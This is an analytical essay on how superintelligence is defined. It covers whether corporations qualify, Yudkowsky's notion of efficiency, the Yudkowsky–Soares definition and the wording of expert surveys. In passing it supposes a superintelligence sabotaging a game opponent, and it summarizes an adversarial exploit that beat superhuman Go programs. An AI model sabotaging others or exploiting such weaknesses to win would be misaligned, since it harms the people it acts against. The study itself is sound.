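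Either reason alone would disqualify an organization. It could be a mediocre intellect, or it could outperform everybody without being an intellect.

### Real-time conversation

Unlike the scientific community, a company has a spokesperson, and someone who phones a drug company can have a conversation with whoever answers. This counts as a conversation with the company only if an organization gets credit for what one member does alone. In that case, the company does at least as well in any domain as its best employee, and it no longer does much worse than a human brain at conversation.

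Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence requires a large lead over humans in social skills, so conversation can't be one of the exceptions it permits. A company doesn't converse much better than a person does, so Bostrom's conclusion that companies aren't superintelligences holds, even though his example of conversation doesn't fit them well.

Organizations are also slow to think through anything new. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from the American retailer Target. An employee can react as fast as anyone else, but Target as an organization adds no new thinking at that moment. It may have been smarter than any individual in arranging for an employee to be there, but that probably took months or years.

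### "Not intellects"

Bostrom did not explain what makes something an intellect. He left open whether a superintelligence is conscious and allowed it to be "an ensemble of networked computers", so neither consciousness nor a single body can be the test. He may have meant that the parts must be closely connected, as neurons are and employees are not, but he did not say how close the connection must be.

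By 2014 Bostrom no longer ruled out organizations in principle. Under his definition, people can be the smaller intellects in a collective superintelligence, but the collective must far outperform any existing organization, so no current company qualifies. He allowed that present-day humanity might be approaching superintelligence by the standards of the Pleistocene, when early hunter-gatherers lived.

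Genewein and colleagues treat a large organization as a benchmark for superintelligence rather than as a candidate. They require an ASI to beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, which is roughly what a large research company is.

### The case that organizations qualify

The science fiction writer Stross (2018) called corporations "very old, very slow AIs" in *Dude, you broke the future!*, a talk to a congress of hackers. He dates their invention to between 1553 and 1844, the year a British law let people register a company as a separate legal person for a fee. Companies are artificial, they pursue goals, and they replace employees much as a body replaces its cells. Whatever their other goals, they must bring in money, or they go bust or a bigger company buys them. This suggests that a company can have aims its members don't share, but it doesn't show how well a company thinks.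 Stross didn't claim that companies are cleverer than people at everything.

The computer scientist Danny Hillis calls corporations and nation states superintelligences. In *Emergences*, Hillis (2019) describes them as much more powerful than individuals in some ways and much weaker in others. A corporation, for example, can follow the details of bills going through Congress in a way no individual can. In *I Think, Therefore AI*, Hillis (2015) points out that people could not build a computer or feed seven billion people without such organizations.

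Hillis thinks computers have made corporations more unified. Employees could previously ignore a senseless or unkind policy, but often cannot once it is built into the software. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that the East India Company had achieved similar unity without computers, by training clerks to write and calculate so uniformly that any of them could replace another. The psychologist Alison Gopnik suggested that even a community of foragers might be a superintelligence compared with its individual members. If she is right, superintelligence existed before farming, and the word no longer refers to something people could await or fear.

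Thomas Malone, who studies organizations at MIT, avoids this difficulty by using a separate word, "supermind". His book *Superminds* (2018) defines it as a group of individuals who act together in ways that seem intelligent. Companies, markets, democracies and neighbourhoods can all qualify. A supermind need not be a superintelligence, because the group only has to seem intelligent and doesn't have to outperform anyone.

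The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit give the best answer to the claim that organizations are "not intellects". In *Group Agency* (2011), they argue that some groups are agents in their own right, with judgements that are not simply those of their members. Suppose a drug company launches a product only if it is both effective and safe, and three directors vote.

| | Is it effective? | Is it safe? | Launch it? |
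|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | yes | yes | yes |
| Director B | yes | no | no |
| Director C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each director is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions for a launch and still rejects the launch. The board can restore consistency by letting the votes on the two conditions decide the launch, but it then launches a drug that two of its three directors think it should not launch. Nobody can infer the company's decision from its directors' opinions about the launch, so it makes some sense to say that the company has a view of its own.

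This makes the board an agent but not a clever one. If director B is right about safety, the company would have done better to ask B alone.

The forum post *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* counts a group's computers as part of the organization and points out that economists routinely model organizations as having preferences. It also reports an objection from Luke Muehlhauser (lukeprog) that organizations are less versatile than human beings. That objection would apply even if everyone agreed that organizations were agents.

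### The limits of adding people

The Arbital wiki's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* accepts that corporations are superhuman at work that many people can do in parallel. Boeing, for example, can presumably design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could alone. But if a company the size of Microsoft had taken up the board game Go in 2010, it probably would not have played far above the level of its strongest player, and it would have lost to the world champion. The entry suggests that corporate strategy is more like Go than like designing an airliner, since outsiders can often see a better plan than the one a company is following.

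Extra employees don't make anyone think faster, either. *are corporations superintelligent* observes that no number of people could write an operating system in one minute, and that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity, where Einstein succeeded.

Collectives are limited partly by how slowly their members can share information. Coupé and colleagues estimate that speech carries about 39 bits per second. At that rate, an hour's talk carries about 140,000 bits, or 18 kilobytes, which is usually less than a hundredth of the size of a phone photo. Adding staff therefore helps little with a problem that one person has to hold in mind all at once.

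The history of companies also counts against the view that they meet Good's standard. His argument for an intelligence explosion would apply equally to an organization that far surpassed everyone at all intellectual activities, including designing organizations. Yet companies have existed for centuries without causing such an explosion. Arbital explains that a company's thinking happens almost entirely in human brains, which the company cannot redesign. When companies try to improve how they think, they often end up with more bureaucracy.

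Bostrom's definitions do not require a superintelligence to improve itself, so evidence about self-improvement does not affect whether companies fit them. The Go example is stronger evidence that companies do not qualify, because it represents a large class of tasks in which a company does not greatly outperform its best member.

### Experiments on small groups

Psychologists have compared groups with individuals for a century. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* (2016) collects studies in which groups usually did better, but not at every task. In a 1932 study, groups of four solved more logic puzzles than individuals did, and members often caught each other's mistakes. In a 1938 study, groups were better at solving crosswords but not at making them. In a 1952 study, groups of four were no better than pairs at a version of twenty questions.

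Some of a group's advantage comes from averaging. If people guess an object's weight and each guess is typically off by 10 kilograms, in random directions, the average of *n* guesses is typically off by 10/√*n*. A hundred people would miss by about 1 kilogram. But if the object looks 3 kilograms heavier to everyone than it is, adding more guesses doesn't remove that error.

In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley, Malone and three others asked whether a group has a general level of intelligence, as a person seems to. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a single statistical factor typically accounts for 30 to 50 percent of the differences in their scores. They looked for the same pattern in groups made up of 699 people in total.

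In the first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiation, then played checkers against a computer. One factor accounted for 43 percent of the differences between groups, and the next for only 18 percent. A group's score on the main factor correlated at 0.52 with its checkers result, accounting for about 27 percent of the variation. A second study, of 152 groups, found a similar factor that accounted for 44 percent of the differences. But *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* reports that this factor correlated at 0.28 with results on the second study's final task, an architectural design, accounting for about 8 percent of the variation.

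The members' own intelligence seemed to matter surprisingly little. Across both studies, a group's score correlated at only 0.15 with its members' average intelligence and 0.19 with that of its cleverest member. Groups did better when their members were good at judging emotions from photographs of eyes, and worse when a few people did most of the talking.

Other researchers have disputed nearly every part of this. In *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, Crede and Howardson (2017) argued that there was not yet enough evidence for a general factor, and Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta found that individual IQ accounted for about 80 percent of the differences between groups, almost the opposite of the original result. In *Collective intelligence is not necessarily present in virtual groups*, Barlow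 reports that online groups' performance depended more on the task and on how members communicated than on members' intelligence.

*g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) combined results from 857 groups and found a correlation of 0.26 between the collective intelligence factor and performance on other group tasks. The factor therefore accounts for about 7 percent of the variation in performance, and more than half of the groups came from studies that did not control for members' IQ. *High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024) reported a new experiment with 29 groups of students and found that two factors fitted the data better than one, though 29 groups is a small sample for such a comparison.

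Woolley's own view has also become more complicated. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) analysed 1,356 groups and favoured a hierarchical model with separate factors for memory, attention and reasoning.

If the original finding of a general factor is right, some groups are better than others across many tasks, which is a reason to treat a group as having abilities of its own. But the finding compares groups with other groups, so it does not show that any group is far ahead of the best individual. The groups also had two to five members, so the results may not apply to a company of fifty thousand.

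### The World against Kasparov, and prediction markets

A much larger group, of more than 50,000 people, played Garry Kasparov over the Internet in 1999 as "the World". They had a day to vote on each move, and several strong young players suggested moves. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

The World team played far better than most of its voters could have played alone, and the game was close for a long time. But it lost to one player, Garry Kasparov, which supports Arbital's view of tasks that don't divide well. The test was not entirely fair, since Kasparov could read the public forum where his opponents discussed their plans.

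Prediction markets combine opinions better than a vote does, because confident people can bet more. Joyce Berg, Forrest Nelson and Thomas Rietz compared the Iowa Electronic Markets with 964 polls from five American presidential elections and found that the market was closer to the eventual result 74 percent of the time. Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz studied markets inside Google, Ford and a third company, and found that the markets reduced the squared error of expert forecasts by up to 25 percent. A 25 percent reduction makes the typical error about 13 percent smaller, which is useful but too small to count as "much smarter" than the experts.

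A market is also a very narrow candidate. Its prices may be good estimates, but each price covers only the question that people are trading on. A market can't write a contract or console a friend, and nobody can ask it to explain its prices.

### A drug company and its best scientist

Consider a drug company with 50,000 employees, and compare it with its best scientist.

The company is far ahead of its best scientist at discovery. Suppose a thousand of its chemists each have an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a certain compound this year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 percent. If the best scientist is ten times as likely to find it as a typical colleague, her chance is 1 percent. The company can also test the compound for safety and run trials in a dozen countries, which she could not do alone in a lifetime. But if finding the compound requires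 an idea that only she could have, the company's chance is the same as hers.

To hold a conversation, the company has to choose someone to speak for it. If it chooses well, it may be better at conversation than the scientist, but no better than the most charming person on its staff. If a committee drafts every reply, the scientist is easily better.

She is perhaps a decent club player at chess, and at least one of the company's 50,000 employees is probably stronger. The company would then beat her but lose to the world champion. With a free chess program, either she or the company could beat everyone alive. *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation* assumes that corporations don't use AI, because otherwise the comparison becomes circular. The comparison here only requires that both sides have the same software or that neither has any.

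The company's results lead to different verdicts under different definitions.

| Definition | Does the company qualify? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | no | it is not a machine |
| Vinge, 1993 | unclear | it is a network of computers and their users, but it may not have "woken up" |
| Bostrom, 1998 | no | it is not much better than the best people at conversation or chess |
| Bostrom, 2014, general definition | no | its lead is large in some domains but not in virtually all |
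| Bostrom, 2014, collective form | no | it does not far outperform existing organizations |
| Genewein and colleagues | no | the experts it must beat are about as numerous as its own staff |

### Whether "intellect" is a useful condition

Good's definition is the only one under which a company's status depends on what kind of thing it is. Bostrom's definitions exclude companies on performance alone, so he did not need to add that companies are not intellects.

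A definition that requires a large margin over the best individual excludes humanity as a whole, even without the word "intellect", because humanity has no great lead at chess, poetry or conversation. If humanity may delegate each task to whoever does it best, it never does worse than any individual, and it does better in every domain where teamwork helps. Under a definition that let groups qualify and required only a slight lead in most domains, superintelligence might therefore have existed for thousands of years.

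Keeping the condition could also exclude too much. Suppose the drug company replaces its employees one at a time with AI agents, each better than the person it replaces, until no people are left. The agents do the same jobs and exchange the same kinds of messages. Eventually the company far outperforms every person and every older company, at conversation and chess as well as discovery. If the original company was not an intellect because its parts were separate minds exchanging messages, then the new one is not an intellect either, and so is not a superintelligence.

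Few people would accept that a company of AI agents could not be a superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues allow millions of copies of a program to count as one ASI. A definition could include a company of agents but exclude a company of people only if "intellect" referred to what the parts are made of, and Bostrom deliberately leaves that open in his definition.

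## Superintelligence as efficiency relative to humans

Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to make no mistakes that people could predict, and he called an agent with this property "efficient". The idea offers a way to compare a machine with people without measuring how far ahead it is. He set out much of his theory of AI on the wiki Arbital in about 2015 and 2016. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* gives companies' predictable mistakes as a further reason why they are not superintelligences. When a company dismisses its chief executive, for example, its share price often jumps at once, because many investors had known for years that the company was making a mistake.

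### Five levels of performance

Yudkowsky based his definition of superintelligence on five levels of performance within a domain, though the definition itself does not mention efficiency. Most of the examples below come from a longer scale in Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal*.

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | nobody could do better | checkers programs since 2007 |
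| Strongly superhuman | beats every human by a significant margin | computers at fast arithmetic |
| Weakly superhuman | usually beats every human, and always beats most of them | Deep Blue, which lost one of its six games against Kasparov in 1997 |
| Par-human | about as good as most humans | a home chess computer of 1991, judged against strong amateurs |
| Subhuman | worse than most humans | a chess program of 1966, judged against masters |

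A superintelligence must be strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain. If limit(d) is the highest possible score in domain d, then either p(s,d) > best(d) + m or p(s,d) = limit(d) must hold for every d.

The second option lets a machine pass at tic-tac-toe, where it can only match a careful adult because both play optimally. The top level in the table is therefore not always superhuman. Yudkowsky added that a superintelligence that badly wanted to win a real game might sabotage its opponent, but it would then be competing in a much wider domain than the board game.

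The definition is awkward for domains where people are nearly perfect. Suppose the highest possible score for transcribing clear speech is 100, the best human scores 98 and a machine scores 99. If a significant margin means ten points, the machine is neither strongly superhuman nor optimal, so it isn't a superintelligence, no matter how good it is at everything else.

A tester also has to know where the limit is. Computer scientists have worked out perfect play in checkers, but nobody knows how well anything could predict what a person will do next. *The Power of Intelligence* argues that predictions about the human brain have a limit, even for a mind with unlimited cognitive ability. A machine that reached that limit while only slightly ahead of people would qualify, but people might wrongly conclude that it had fallen short.

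### Estimates that nobody can correct

An agent is epistemically efficient relative to a group of people if they cannot predict any bias in its estimates. Yudkowsky's example is the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun. A superintelligence would probably get the number wrong, but nobody should expect its guess to be 10 percent too low on the grounds that hydrogen atoms are light. If people can think of that reason, the machine can too, and would already have corrected its estimate.

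The nearest familiar case is the price of a heavily traded share. Suppose a share costs $100 today and has a 90 percent chance of costing $101 tomorrow and a 10 percent chance of costing $91. As an estimate of tomorrow's price, $100 is certain to be wrong, and anyone who predicts a rise will be right nine times out of ten. But the average of tomorrow's prices is 0.9 × 101 + 0.1 × 91 = $100, so a buyer gains nothing on average. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* makes the same point about markets that rise on most days. People can therefore know which way an efficient estimate will probably err and still be unable to improve it on average.

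If the chance of a rise were 95 percent instead, the average would be $100.50, and buyers would push the price up until the average gain of 50 cents a share disappeared. Traders correct a market's mistakes because they profit from doing so, whereas an efficient machine would have to find its own mistakes by thinking.

Efficiency differs from accuracy. Suppose one machine's estimates are always 10 percent too low, and another's are 20 percent too high or too low, with no pattern that anyone can detect. The first machine is more accurate, but it isn't efficient, because anyone who notices the bias can correct it. The second may be efficient relative to people who have no better way of making the estimate, but not relative to people who can also consult the first machine, because its corrected estimates will reveal the second machine's errors.

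### Plans that nobody can improve

An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to a group of people if they cannot think of a strategy that would serve its goals better than the one it chooses. Suppose someone predicts that a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips will carry out a plan expected to yield 1,000 of them, and a listener thinks of another plan expected to yield 1,200. If the machine is efficient, the listener should reject the prediction, unless the first plan is better than it looks or the second has a hidden flaw. Vingean uncertainty means the listener should not predict the second plan either, because the machine may have found an even better one.

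*Appreciating the Power of Intelligence* applies the test to the film *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, in which an AI tries to exterminate humanity by lifting a city into the sky and dropping it. Many viewers can think of a surer method, so Ultron is not efficient. In December 2024, the authors asked the AI model GPT-4o whether Ultron had better options, and it listed many.

The usual example of instrumental efficiency is a chess engine. If an engine makes a move that looks like a blunder to an amateur, the amateur should assume she has missed something. Suppose, for illustration, that the engine makes a visible mistake once in 10,000 moves and the amateur misjudges one position in ten. When the two disagree, the odds that the amateur is wrong are about 1,000 to 1. A grandmaster with hours to study the board might misjudge one position in a thousand. The odds that she is wrong are then only 10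 to 1, so she has some reason to check her analysis before dismissing it.

The engine is therefore efficient, for practical purposes, relative to the amateur but not to the grandmaster. Similarly, Magnus Carlsen is efficient relative to most chess players but not to Stockfish. A player who is only moderately better than her opponent is not efficient relative to him, because she will sometimes make blunders that he recognizes.

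### What the test needs and what it drops

Bostrom's 2014 definition requires a machine to perform far better than humans, whereas efficiency does not require it to perform better at all. For example, anyone who says that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads is efficient relative to all humanity on that question, even though everyone else can give the same answer. A machine can pass either test and fail the other.

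| System | Bostrom, 2014 | Efficient relative to all humanity? |
|---|---|---|
| Far ahead of everyone in every domain, but with a recurring mistake that experts can spot | passes | no |
| Exactly as good as the best human effort in every domain, with no mistake that anyone can find | fails | yes |

Arbital describes an agent that is efficient in all domains relative to all humanity as "almost surely superintelligent". The "almost" is necessary because an efficient agent could exactly tie with humanity, as the second system does. Such a tie would be very unlikely, because a machine that found everything people can find would probably also find things they cannot.

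A reader of the entry tried to prove that superintelligence guarantees efficiency. The reader argued that predicting the errors in one's own estimates is a task, so a superintelligence must be better at it than humans are, and would notice and correct any bias that they noticed. But a machine can be better than people at finding its errors overall and still miss one that they catch. The argument also depends on a definition of superintelligence that covers every task, since a definition that covers "virtually all" tasks could exclude finding errors.

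Instrumental efficiency also depends on the machine's goals, which Bostrom's definition leaves out. Suppose a machine says something hurtful to a grieving friend. If its goal was to console her, anyone who can think of kinder words has found a mistake, but if it was indifferent to her grief, its words may have served its goals well. A machine whose only goal was to print the number seven could be instrumentally efficient with almost no ability, but it would fail the full test, which also requires good estimates in every domain.

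Finally, the definition has to specify which people count and what tools they may use. An amateur with Stockfish on her phone can find Carlsen's mistakes, so Carlsen is efficient relative to her only if she plays unaided. A comment on *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, a forum post about "strategically superhuman" agents, raises a similar difficulty. If the comparison includes people whom AI has made more capable, the standard rises as AI improves, and it might be that no system ever meets it.

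### Prediction and steering

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers about the danger of superintelligence. They divide intelligence into predicting the world and steering it towards a chosen outcome. As quoted in *Book Review*, a largely favourable account of the book, they define a superintelligence as a mind "much more capable than any human" at almost every kind of prediction and steering problem, excluding problems that leave little room to improve on human performance.

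This replaces "every" in the Arbital definition with "almost every", and replaces the requirement to be optimal with the exemption. The machine that scored 99 at transcribing speech, when the best human scored 98, would no longer fail, because a domain with two points left to gain doesn't count. The word "much" still requires a margin. The book's introduction uses a looser definition, in which an AI becomes a superintelligence once it exceeds every human at almost every mental task. A machine slightly better than the best human in each domain would meet that definition but not the later one.

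Neither wording includes efficiency, but the idea remains, as "relative efficiency", in the book's online supplement, which includes *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*. The two forms of relative efficiency, epistemic and instrumental, correspond to prediction and steering, the two kinds of work in the definition.

Yudkowsky and Soares think prediction can be measured objectively. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 80 percent. If her score is the probability she gave to whatever happens, she expects to average 0.68 by saying 80 percent and 0.8 by claiming to be certain of rain, so she has a reason to exaggerate. If her score is the natural logarithm of that probability, she does best by reporting what she believes. She then expects to average about −0.50 by saying 80 percent and about −0.54 by saying 90 percent, and claiming certainty risks an infinite penalty.

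Steering has no such measure until someone specifies the destination. A driver who arrives at a supermarket has steered well if he wanted groceries and badly if he was trying to reach a hospital.

Reason's review *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that the book conflates understanding with acting. An economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict a journey time without driving the car. If intelligence includes steering by definition, the review argues, then every sufficiently intelligent system must be an agent that shapes the world, and the book assumes its conclusion.

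The supplement's partial answer is that good prediction itself takes steering, because a scientist who wants to predict something new has to plan experiments and decide what to think about next. This makes it plausible that a very good predictor would have some skill at planning, but not that it would try to change the world for its own ends. A simpler answer is that a system that understood everything and steered nothing would not be a superintelligence in the book's sense. But a definition cannot make anything an agent, so Yudkowsky and Soares would still have to show that developers are likely to build a system that steers.

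*Book Review* raises a different doubt, that people and AI systems seldom steer deliberately and mostly predict, follow habits and let things play out. That may describe how minds usually behave, but the definition concerns what a mind can do. A habit can also be an efficient way to reach a goal when thinking takes a lot of time or effort.

The exemption for problems with little room to improve leaves open who decides how much room there is. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) considers problems with missing data. Recent American election polls commonly get answers from fewer than 2 percent of the people they contact. Suppose exactly 2 percent answer, and 55 percent of those support one candidate. These supporters make up 1.1 percent of everyone contacted, and the 98 percent who did not answer might all support her or all oppose her.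 Without further assumptions, her true support could be anywhere from 1.1 to 99.1 percent. Contacting ten times as many people would not narrow the range if the response rate stayed the same.

Only a different kind of data or an additional assumption can help, and Dominitz and Manski see no sign that AI systems based on current machine learning will handle such problems better than people do. As with tic-tac-toe, whether a machine could do better depends on whether it may go beyond what it is given. If the task is only to analyse the poll, there may be no room to improve, and the 2025 definition would exempt it. But a machine asked to find out whom people support might do much better by finding another source of data.

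Missing data can also make it impossible to say whether a plan is a mistake. Suppose treatment A would cure 60 percent of patients if the people who dropped out of a trial resemble those who stayed, and 30 percent if they do not, while treatment B would cure 45 percent either way. Without a credible probability for each case, nobody can show that a machine was wrong to choose A or B. They could show a mistake only if the machine chose a treatment that was worse than another in both cases, such as one that would cure 40 percent in the first case and 25 percent in the second.

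### Whether anyone could show that a machine is efficient

Testers can prove that a machine is not efficient by finding one predictable mistake, but they cannot prove that it is efficient by failing to find one, however many times they try. If 300 independent attempts fail, a tester can be about 95 percent confident that such attempts succeed less than 1 percent of the time. The failures give little evidence about whether an unusual, untried attack would work.

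Go programs had a weakness of this kind. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that a program trained to exploit other programs found a way to capture large rings of their stones. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method and beat KataGo and Leela Zero, which top professionals normally cannot beat. He won 14 of 15 games against a third program, the strongest then available on a popular Go server, and also beat it after giving it a nine-stone head start. These programs were far better than people at ordinary Go, but they were not efficient relative to someone who knew this method.

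Chess engines also misjudge positions. The Spectator Australia describes a game from April 2025 in which Stockfish rated its position as a near-certain win, until its opponent, the engine Leela, gave up its queen for a defence that Stockfish had missed. People could easily see the point of the move once it was played. Efficiency concerns only mistakes that people can predict, so this game is weaker evidence than the Go games, because another engine found the move.

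These cases make efficiency a poor test for certifying a real machine. Yudkowsky mostly used it to reject stories in which a supposedly brilliant AI overlooks something obvious. That use requires no proof that a machine is efficient, because the AI's extreme capability is already a premise of the story. But the premise can be too strong for the conclusion someone wants to draw from it, as someone acknowledges in a reply on the Arbital page.

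Teaming people with machines is a more sensitive test. On Arbital's longer scale, a machine is efficient when human advice adds nothing to its performance. *Modeling the Centaur* reports that in "freestyle" chess tournaments between 2005 and 2008, teams of humans and machines outperformed both the best humans and the best machines alone. The machines therefore had not reached that level. The scale puts chess programs at about that level in 2016. *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* says more cautiously that a human might still find a better move than the program's.

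Correspondence chess, which allows players to use engines, suggests that the caution was justified. *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess?* proposes, with low confidence, that people still help by telling the engine which openings to analyse deeply. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, a player recounts beating the reigning Russian correspondence champion with a new, human-inspired opening move. If such advice improves a program's results even slightly, the program isn't efficient, although it would easily beat any unaided human. Efficiency can therefore be a much stricter standard than beating humans by a large margin.

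A machine might also be efficient in some domains and not in others. *Superhuman isn't well specified* describes a hypothetical system that is superhuman at persuading people to donate $5 but subhuman at persuading them to join a monastery. Someone who tested only small donations might call it efficient at persuasion. Yudkowsky addresses this by naming the domain each time and calling an agent simply "efficient" only if it is efficient in every domain.

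Defining superintelligence as efficiency relative to humans leaves out most of the machines people are likely to have to deal with first. A commenter on the Arbital page argued that the danger and economic value of AI don't change much when a machine becomes better than people in every way. A machine that could design weapons but wrote worse letters than people do would not be efficient in this sense, but it would still be dangerous. The commenter concluded that efficiency is sufficient for many interesting effects but necessary for almost none. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* accepts much of this, describing efficiency as a sufficient but not a necessary condition for an AI to anticipate human tactics. Yudkowsky likewise expected most problems in controlling AI to appear before full superintelligence, and wanted researchers to identify the particular ability behind each one.

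## How surveys of AI researchers have worded the question

A survey that asks AI researchers when they expect superintelligence has to put the idea into a question that busy people will answer. Most early polls asked only about machines at the human level. Bruce Klein's informal 2007 survey was an exception. It asked about "greater-than-human level AI", a phrase as loose as Vinge's. The best-known early poll to ask about AI beyond the human level is Müller and Bostrom's (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*.

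### The polls of 2012 and 2013

Müller and Bostrom avoided terms such as "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence" because respondents might associate them with particular groups or opinions. They coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a machine that can do most human jobs "at least as well as a typical human". Their question about superintelligence doesn't use that word either, although the invitation to the most-cited researchers gave the title of Bostrom's forthcoming book, *Superintelligence*.

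Respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist at some point. They then gave the probability that there would be machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions" within 2 years of HLMI, and within 30 years of it. The online form has "any human" instead of "every human", which probably made no difference.

| Group | Responses | Median, within 2 years | Median, within 30 years |
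|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 10% | 60% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 5% | 55% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 10% | 75% |

The paper's summary reports that experts expect superintelligence less than 30 years after HLMI. That fits the median probability of 75 percent across all respondents, but the most-cited researchers thought it as likely as not. The overall median is high largely because 42 percent of the responses came from people from the conferences on artificial general intelligence. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, pointed out that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading experts in AI.

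Some people refused to answer, including the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of AI, who called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not responded, to see whether their views differed, but only three answered.

### The surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023

The research group AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences. Its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* also told respondents to assume that HLMI would exist, but asked about "machine intelligence that is vastly better than humans at all professions". A note in brackets defined this as "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper". The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* used the same wording.

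| Survey | Took part | Answered this question | Median, within 2 years | Median, within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | about 214 | 10% | 50% |
| 2022 | 738 | 371 | 10% | 60% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | about 282 | 10% | 60% |

The 2023 survey was the largest of its kind, but each participant received only some of the questions, so fewer people answered this one than in 2022. Answers also varied widely around the medians. In 2016, the middle half of the answers for the two-year horizon ranged from 1 to 25 percent.

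The rise from 50 to 60 percent does not necessarily mean that anyone changed their mind. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reports that only about 6 percent of the 2022 survey's respondents had also taken the earlier one.

Published accounts of these surveys sometimes change the wording of the questions. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the 2016 question as being about "all tasks" instead of all professions. In one sentence on the 2023 results, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) omits "vastly" and gives the longer period as 20 years. The paper's table has 30 years, as does the journal version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, published in October 2025.

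### From domains to professions

Both questions resemble Bostrom's 2014 definition, but each changes it in ways that could reverse the verdict on a machine.

| Wording | Comparator | Scope | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2014 | humans | virtually all domains of interest | greatly exceeds |
| Müller and Bostrom | every human | most professions | greatly surpasses |
| AI Impacts | humans | all professions | vastly more capable or vastly cheaper |

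Bostrom's definition is about cognitive performance, but many professions also require manual work. A machine that outthought every surgeon and electrician but could not perform surgery or install a socket might be a superintelligence by his definition, yet it would fail a test that covered all professions. A test of professions also gives less weight to some mental abilities, such as consoling a grieving friend, which nobody does as a job, though counsellors do something similar.

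"Most" is much weaker than "virtually all". If there are 800 professions, a machine could satisfy Müller and Bostrom's wording by greatly surpassing everyone in 401 of them, even if it were useless in the other 399. Those 401 might employ only a small share of workers. Müller and Bostrom admitted that their definition of HLMI should have said whether "most" referred to professions or to the people working in them, and their superintelligence question has the same ambiguity.

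AI Impacts changed "most" to "all", which made the scope as strict as Good's, since machines would not qualify if people kept up with them in even one profession. But it also allowed machines to qualify by being cheaper, which made the margin much easier to reach. Machines that did every job exactly as well as the people who do it now, for a thousandth of the wages, would be "vastly better" in the survey's sense without being more intelligent than anybody.

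HLMI, as these surveys define it, is already cheaper than human workers. If its cost then halved every two years, it would fall about 33,000-fold in 30 years. A respondent who expected such a fall and took the note in brackets literally should have answered close to 100 percent to the 30-year question. The medians of 50 and 60 percent suggest that many respondents thought mainly about capability, or expected costs to fall much more slowly.

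### A delay instead of a date

Both surveys asked how soon superintelligence would follow HLMI, not the year in which it would arrive, because the delay bears on Good's intelligence explosion. If machines that can do human work soon design much better ones, the delay should be short. Müller and Bostrom interpreted the 10 percent estimate for superintelligence within two years of HLMI as a low probability of a "fast takeoff", and AI Impacts put its question in a section on the intelligence explosion.

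People who doubt that HLMI will ever exist can also answer a question about a delay. In the earlier poll, 28 of the 170 respondents ticked "never" when asked for the year by which HLMI would be 90 percent likely, but they could still say what they thought would happen if it came.

The computer scientist Oren Etzioni asked for a date instead. In 2016 he polled fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, using Bostrom's 1998 definition, and 80 replied. Walsh notes that they could choose from only four answers. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5 percent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent chose more than 25 years and 25 percent chose never.

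Etzioni took this as evidence that experts did not share Bostrom's concern, but the result is close to what the most-cited researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey had said. Their median year for an even chance of HLMI was 2050, with superintelligence later, so most of them would presumably have chosen "more than 25 years" too. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2045 and someone who expects it in 3000 would both choose that option.

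Getting a date from the delay takes some arithmetic. Müller and Bostrom's respondents as a whole put the even chance of HLMI at 2040. If the delay does not depend on when HLMI arrives, the chance of superintelligence by 2070 is at least

0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375,

and somewhat higher if HLMI might arrive after 2040 and lead to superintelligence quickly. For the most-cited researchers the same calculation gives at least 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 percent, by 2080. These are rough figures, because multiplying two medians does not give the median of what each person would have said.

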